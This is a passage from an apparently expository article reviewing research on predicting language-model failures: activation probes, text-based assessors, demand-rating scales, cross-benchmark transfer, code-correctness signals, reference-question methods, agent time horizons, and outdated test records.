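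Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take the probe's lead on the other sets as evidence that activations contain a signal of the model's own competence that the question's text doesn't. A simpler possible explanation is that the probe detects how well known the subject of a question is, which another model's activations would also show. In the set on birth years, the highest-scoring correct answers for one model concerned Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Any language model trained on a large amount of text has probably learned when such people were born, and its activations may reflect how often a name appeared in that text. An embedding made for searching text may represent fame less well, which could explain the probe's lead.

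Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) test this more directly in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's results on questions from the MMLU exam. A fine-tuned copy of a model can use everything the original computes from the prompt. If that gave it privileged information, each model should be best at predicting its own results.

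A fine-tuned Llama was no better than a fine-tuned Qwen at predicting whether Llama would answer correctly. When the predictors saw only the question, Llama classified 77.6% of cases correctly and Qwen 78.2%. But Llama answered 78.3% of the MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have scored about as well, and we can't tell from accuracy whether one predictor ranked the questions better. When the predictors also saw the answers, Qwen predicted both models' results better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects, which helps it recognise a wrong answer whichever model wrote it.

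Another experiment is more convincing. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters on the answers and results of eight models, including its own. The fine-tuned model predicted Qwen's results with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a copy trained only on Qwen's results. The other models' results evidently helped, although including them also meant about eight times as much training data. In a version that saw only the question and the chosen option, removing the subject model's name lowered the AUROC slightly, from 0.852 to 0.847, so most of what this version had learned applied to all the models.

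### Separating difficulty from the model's own state

A high AUROC can't show that a predictor has detected anything specific to a model. Suppose models A and B each answer 60 of 100 prompts correctly. Both are right on 50 and both are wrong on 30. On 10 prompts only A is right, and on another 10 only B is. A predictor forecasts 1 where both succeed, 0 where both fail and 0.5 where they disagree, so it always gives the same forecast for both models. Its AUROC for model A is

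(50 × 40 + 10 × 30 + ½ × 10 × 10) / (60 × 40) = 0.98.

Yet on the 20 prompts where the models disagree, its AUROC is 0.5. Those prompts would show whether a probe reads A's own state.

It would also help to compare the probe with two other predictors. A strong assessor that reads the text and learns from the same results would show whether the activations contain information beyond what can be learned from the question. The second predictor is a probe trained on model B's activations to predict A's results. If it does as well as a probe on A's activations, then A's activations have no special value. The table shows to what extent each study's main results include these comparisons.

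| Study | Outside predictor trained on the same results | Another model's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Di Cicco | prompt length | no |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | prompt length and word counts | no |
| Ghasemabadi and Niu | none that reads only text | apparently, from a smaller model of the same family |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | text embeddings | no |
| Xiao and colleagues | a fine-tuned language model | indirectly, through fine-tuning |

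The studies that compared activations with the weakest baselines give the least reason to think that activations are special, however high their AUROC. None of the five includes a separate test on prompts where equally accurate models disagree in its main results. The closest test is the older P(IK) experiment on questions that only one of two models got right, where the forecasts differed little.

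### Choosing a predictor

Developers who have a model's weights still have good reason to use a probe. The one in *No Answer Needed* took less than three minutes to train on an ordinary processor once the activations were available, and it performed as well with 2,560 labelled questions as with nearly 50,000. If the subject model is going to answer, it has to process the prompt anyway, so the probe gets a rich description of the prompt with little extra computation, whereas an assessor has to compute one separately. A probe can also be the better choice when the questions will differ from the training set, at least for factual recall. None of these advantages requires the model to have privileged access to its own failures.

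Users of closed models usually can't see the activations, so they can't train a probe on them or include these models in a router that needs a probe for every candidate. But they could run an open model on the same prompts and train a probe on its activations to predict the closed model's results. The findings of Xiao and colleagues make this worth trying, though they tested only open models with at most 72 billion parameters. A developer could also return a probe's forecast with each answer without releasing the activations, and users could then check the forecasts' calibration against their own records.

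## Whether failure predictions hold on new tasks and new models

Researchers usually test a failure predictor on questions from the same collection as its training data. In use, it will receive prompts from elsewhere, and the subject model will eventually change too. Researchers disagree about what the predictor has learned. It may have learned what makes a question hard, such as the number of reasoning steps, which should carry over to new tasks. Or it may have learned only patterns specific to its benchmark. For example, if a model did badly on the long legal questions in a test, an assessor can predict failure from length and legal vocabulary, but this rule may be useless for a long prompt about cookery. The predictor would do well on more questions from the same benchmark in either case, so only testing it on a different task can show which it has learned.

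### From one benchmark to another

PredictaBoard tests assessors on new tasks. Pacchiardi and colleagues turned the text of each question into numbers using OpenAI's embeddings, two older methods based on vectors for single words, and counts of short word sequences. They trained three classifiers, XGBoost and two forms of logistic regression, on each of these four versions, which gave 492 pairs of model and assessor across 41 subject models. They trained the assessors on part of MMLU-Pro's 11,383 questions, then tested them on another part and on all 5,761 questions of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks chosen because earlier language models did poorly on them. Three of the subject models, all versions of GPT-4o, had no results on BIG-Bench Hard, so that test covers 38 models. All 41 date from 2024 or earlier.

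Even on MMLU-Pro, few of these pairs did much better than chance, and no embedding was consistently best. Results were worse on BIG-Bench Hard, especially in calibration, and different pairs did best. The assessor that scores best on familiar questions may therefore not be the best one for new questions.

The largest errors suggest what the assessors had learned. For one of the best pairs of model and assessor, a GPT-4o model and a logistic regression on OpenAI's embeddings, the researchers listed the successes with the lowest predicted chance of success and the failures with the highest. The unexpected successes were on very long questions, many about law or engineering. One asked for the best defence against a burglary charge for a man who enters an employee's house through an unlocked door to look for stolen equipment. GPT-4o answered it correctly, though the assessor had given it a 36%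 chance. The unexpected failures were on short questions, many of which looked straightforward.

Pacchiardi and colleagues attribute these surprises to the language model because the forecasts were reasonable. But the same errors would appear if the assessor had mostly learned that long legal questions are hard and short ones are easy. That assumption is sensible for MMLU-Pro but could be wrong elsewhere.

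### Describing a prompt by what it demands

An embedding mostly represents what a text is about. In *General Scales*, Zhou and colleagues instead describe each item by what it requires of whoever answers it, using 18 scales they wrote. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and modelling other people's minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and two measure how unusual the item is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. As a rule of thumb, with each extra level, about a tenth as many people could solve the item.

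In one of the paper's examples, a logic puzzle, statements such as "all A are B" link five groups, A to E, and the solver must work out how A relates to E. GPT-4o rates the puzzle on 18 scales, with a separate call for each. It receives the scale's instructions, sample items for every level, and then the puzzle. It reasons step by step, then gives a whole number from 0 to 5. The puzzle might get 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for modelling minds. A nineteenth number is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options and close to 100% for this puzzle.

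A random forest trained on one subject model's results turns these 19 numbers into a forecast. If the model solved about 60% of the training items with similar demands, the forecast will be around 0.6. The forest isn't given the question's text, so it can't learn quirks of the benchmark's wording unless the ratings reflect them. Five of the paper's authors also rated a sample of items by hand. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

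The researchers rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks and collected results for 15 models, the most capable of which was OpenAI's o1. They compared the demand ratings, as predictors, with a random forest on averaged word embeddings and a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters, both of which use the question's text. The table gives averages from the 2025 preprint, with more weight on more accurate subject models. A version of the preprint appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

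| Held out from training | AUROC, demands | AUROC, embeddings | AUROC, Llama | Calibration error, demands | Calibration error, embeddings | Calibration error, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| Whole tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 | 0.022 | 0.047 | 0.075 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 | 0.037 | 0.114 | 0.121 |

On familiar tasks, the predictor trained on demand ratings matched the fine-tuned Llama in AUROC and was better calibrated. It outperformed Llama as the test items became less familiar. Training took 4 seconds per subject model, compared with 300 GPU hours for Llama. However, each new prompt needs 18 calls to GPT-4o, all with written reasoning, which may well cost more than letting the subject model answer. Zhou and colleagues report that six of the scales predict nearly as well as all 18, which would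 cut the number of calls by two thirds.

The demand ratings' lead over Llama depends on the kind of subject model. On unseen benchmarks, the lead is about 0.08 in AUROC for the nine models that answer directly, but only about 0.02 for the six that reason at length first. For o1, the demand ratings scored 0.710 and Llama scored 0.704. The smaller lead is more relevant today because reasoning models have since become standard. The demand ratings were still better calibrated for o1, with an error of 0.015 compared with 0.095 for Llama.

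Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the decline to a shortage of very hard items, since the best models still solved many at level 5. They expect that training data covering more combinations of demands would make results on new benchmarks as good as those on familiar ones, but this hypothesis can't be tested with the study's 20 benchmarks.

### Differences between tasks and within them

A forecaster who knows only how hard each task is on average can get a high AUROC. Take two tasks with 100 prompts each, where the model succeeds on 90 prompts in one and 30 in the other. The forecaster gives 0.9 to every prompt in the easy task and 0.3 to every prompt in the hard one. The AUROC over all 200 prompts is

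[90 × 70 + ½ × (90 × 10 + 30 × 70)] / (120 × 80) = 0.81.

Within each task it is 0.5. The demand ratings also scored 0.81 on unseen tasks, so that score alone doesn't show that they can separate hard prompts from easy ones within a task.

The tasks in *General Scales* range from date arithmetic, which has low demands throughout, to olympiad mathematics. Both *General Scales* and PredictaBoard tested the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so their results can be roughly compared. In *General Scales*, even the old word embeddings predicted GPT-4o's results on random held-out items with an AUROC of 0.852. In PredictaBoard, which tested within MMLU-Pro, few pairs got close to 0.7 for any subject model, although some used much newer embeddings. The classifiers and the amount of training data also differ, but the wider mix of tasks in *General Scales* probably explains much of the gap. The data-wrangling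 assessor's AUROC of about 0.9 also came from a mixture of tasks.

A company deciding which kinds of work to give a model needs failure forecasts that differ between tasks, but a hospital that sends the model only one kind of request needs forecasts that differ from one request to the next. The main results of *General Scales* give a single AUROC per model for the whole collection of tasks, so they don't show how well the forecasts separate failures from successes within one task.

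The embeddings' AUROC of 0.480 on unseen benchmarks is odd, because a predictor that had learned nothing useful should score 0.5. For the largest Llama model it was 0.389. Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall to features that stop being informative when the benchmark changes, but the test procedure may also contribute. For example, if three benchmarks have success rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, a forecaster that always predicts the average of the two it trained on will forecast 0.3 for the easiest benchmark and 0.7 for the hardest. Ranking all the forecasts together then gives an AUROC far below 0.5, even though the forecaster treats every prompt in a benchmark the same. If the researchers pooled the forecasts this way, the embeddings predicted failure better than 0.480 suggests, and the demand ratings reached 0.747 despite the same disadvantage.

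### What survives a shift in code

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) separates two sources of a predictor's ability to tell correct programs from incorrect ones. The researchers had two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write ten programs for each problem, and ran tests to find out which were correct. The predictors judged each program without running it. The simplest, called confidence, is the probability the model assigns to "yes" when asked whether its program is correct. Another is a probe on the model's activations as it processes that question. The researchers trained predictors on problems in one programming language and tested them on different problems in the same language or in another.

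| Subject model and predictor | AUROC, same language | AUROC, another language |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, confidence | 0.759 | 0.755 |
| Qwen3-Coder, probe | 0.878 | 0.790 |
| gpt-oss, confidence | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| gpt-oss, probe | 0.859 | 0.693 |

When the language changed, the Qwen probe lost most of its advantage over confidence, and the gpt-oss probe lost nearly all of its advantage. Confidence predicted failures almost as well as before, because it needs no labelled results and so can't be overfitted to one language.

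The AUROC was much lower when the researchers compared only correct and incorrect programs for the same problem. After a change of language, every method scored between 0.58 and 0.64 on this comparison, against 0.67 to 0.81 over all programs. The predictors had mostly identified which problems the model tends to fail. For Qwen3-Coder, without a change of language, a probe given only the problem did as well as one given the finished program (0.891 and 0.886). For gpt-oss, the probe given the program did better.

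This is a limitation for someone choosing among ten programs, but not for an assessor, which makes one forecast per prompt. Prediction within a single benchmark can work well. The probe's AUROC for predicting whether Qwen3-Coder would solve a problem at least half the time was 0.906 on LiveCodeBench, a collection of algorithmic puzzles, but only 0.671 on BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that use software libraries.

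A predictor may score lower on a new benchmark because it transfers poorly or because failures on that benchmark are harder to predict. A probe trained on Qwen3-Coder's LiveCodeBench programs scored 0.844 on LiveCodeBench and 0.656 on BigCodeBench. But a probe trained on BigCodeBench itself reached only 0.688 there, so most of the drop came from BigCodeBench being harder to predict. The BigCodeBench probe did transfer poorly to LiveCodeBench, where it scored 0.697, compared with 0.844 for the probe trained there and 0.815 for the model's confidence. PredictaBoard trained no assessors on BIG-Bench Hard, so its results there can't distinguish between the two explanations.

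Campos and colleagues also predicted whether the model's yes-or-no verdict on a program would be right, but these predictions transferred worse. For gpt-oss, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.829 on LiveCodeBench to 0.478 on BigCodeBench. A more elaborate probe reads only six dimensions of the activations. The researchers found these dimensions by copying parts of the activations from one run into another until the second run's verdict changed to match the first's. For Qwen3-Coder, this probe kept an AUROC of 0.728 in a new language, compared with 0.668 for the ordinary probe. It had no significant advantage for gpt-oss, or for predicting whether the program itself was correct.

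Agreement between samples, another signal that needs no training, was no more reliable. A measure of how similar the model's activations were across several programs it wrote predicted failure no better than chance for Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench and for gpt-oss on BigCodeBench.

### Placing a new model with a hundred questions

A new model has no large record of results. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) proposes testing it on a small set of reference questions and using other models' records to fill the gap. The assessor receives the new model's successes and failures on those questions, along with a description of the new prompt, such as how similar its embedding is to that of each reference question. If the prompt resembles three reference questions and the model failed all three, the predicted chance of success should be low. The assessor learns how much weight to give these similarities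 from the results of older models that have answered all the questions.

The researchers made the test demanding by choosing new models that differed from the old ones. In one collection, with 37,529 reasoning questions, they trained on the results of OpenAI's models up to GPT-3.5 and predicted those of four versions of GPT-4. In the other, they trained on the results of other companies' models and predicted those of models from Anthropic and Meta. On familiar kinds of question, the method was only slightly worse than an assessor built for the new model alone, which for GPT-4 needed results on about 26,000 questions. Using more than about 100 reference questions improved the predictions little, and choosing the questions at random worked about as well as choosing them by clustering or factor analysis.

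Predictions were much less reliable on new kinds of question. The researchers held out whole categories, such as arithmetic, causal reasoning or legal questions, in seven splits. In four of them, the reference-set assessor did worse than a simpler method that either ignored the new model's results or learned only from that model's 100 results. With a random reference set, the AUROC on unseen arithmetic could fall below 0.4, although prediction on arithmetic otherwise held up fairly well. So the finding that the choice of reference questions hardly matters applies only to familiar tasks.

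The assessors built for a single model also did badly on some of these splits, even though they had that model's full results on the training questions, so in those cases the difficulty came from the new task rather than a new model. The paper suggests that better features might help, but also that language models may be inherently hard to predict on new tasks because their answers are partly random. The later results with demand ratings support the case for better features, although some of the ratings' advantage may come from predicting which tasks are hard overall.

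Part of the problem was that the researchers chose the combination of features and classifier that did best on validation questions of the same kinds as the training questions, which favors methods that fit those kinds closely. OpenAI's embeddings, for example, did best on familiar kinds of questions but often did worse than simple word vectors on new ones. The researchers suggest validating on different kinds of questions instead.

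### Human working time as a predictor for agents

An agent takes many steps to complete a task such as finding and fixing a bug, and the task's instructions may reveal little about the work involved. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Gagan Bansal and others, who could not reliably predict a software-engineering agent's failures.

One simple predictor uses a single feature, the time t that a skilled person would need for the task. It is a logistic curve,

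p(v = 1 | i, s) = σ(β·[log₂ h − log₂ t]).

Here σ is the same function as in RouteLLM's formula, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how fast success declines each time the length doubles. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, calls h the model's time horizon. Fitting the curve for a new model requires only its results on tasks that people have timed.

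With a horizon of one hour and β = 0.6, the forecast chance of success is 77% for a 15-minute task and 23% for a four-hour task. A user who needs a 99% chance of success would have to keep to tasks shorter than about 18 seconds. A cautious user may therefore be able to use a model with a long horizon for only a very small range of tasks.

Longer tasks fail more often partly because they offer more opportunities for error. For this reason, *General Scales* includes a scale called volume, which rises with the logarithm of human working time. In the paper's example, an exercise with ten simple additions counts as correct only if all ten answers are correct. If each addition has an independent 97% chance of being right, the whole exercise has a 74% chance.

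The curve gives the same forecast for every task that would take a person one hour, so its AUROC among those tasks is 0.5. It can't show that an agent is good at repairing programs but poor at designing web pages. Someone also has to estimate how long a person would take, which may be difficult for a task nobody has done before.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, testers need both successes and failures on tasks around that length. A model with a very long horizon succeeds on most shorter tasks, so those results do little to locate its limit. Suppose the longest tasks in a set are ten that take eight hours each. At β = 0.6, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete 6.5 of them on average, and one with a 32-hour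 horizon 7.7. Random variation can easily hide a difference of about one task. For one-hour tasks, the predicted success rates are 92% and 95%, so the curve remains usable for short tasks even when its midpoint is uncertain.

### Test records that expire

A test record describes the model version that produced it, and providers often replace versions. On 4 January 2024, OpenAI retired some of the models tested in *100 instances is all you need*, after the researchers had collected their results. Those results can still help train an assessor for later models, but nobody can test the retired models on new questions.

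Updating a language model can make an assessor's predictions wrong even if the model's accuracy stays the same. Suppose the old and new versions each answer 80 of 100 reference questions correctly, but the new one fails 10 that the old one solved and solves 10 that the old one failed. A fifth of the assessor's records are now out of date. Recalibration would be enough if all the success rates had risen or fallen together, but here the ranking of questions by success rate has changed, so the assessor needs new results. Testers could detect the change by comparing the two versions question by question, provided they also run one version twice to measure how many results differ by chance.

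With a reference-set assessor, the user can enter the new version's results on the 100 reference questions and get new forecasts without retraining the assessor. This works less well when a model gets nearly all of them right, because a model that answers 98 correctly leaves only two failures as evidence of its weaknesses. Harder reference questions would help, but the assessor also needs older models' results on them, and some of those models may no longer be available.

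Demand ratings last longer because they describe the question, not the model. After an update, the developer has to run the new version on the rated items and retrain the forest, which takes seconds. But GPT-4o produces the ratings, and if it becomes unavailable, another model will have to rate new prompts and may use the scales differently. It would be safest to have the replacement re-rate the training items too.

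Published test questions can also appear in a later model's training data. The model may then answer them from memory, and an assessor trained on those successes will overestimate the model's success on new prompts of the same kind. Zhou and colleagues included their scale for unusual items partly to detect this, since a model is more likely to have memorised a common question than a rare one. A developer can check more directly by comparing the assessor's forecasts with results on prompts written after the model's training ended.
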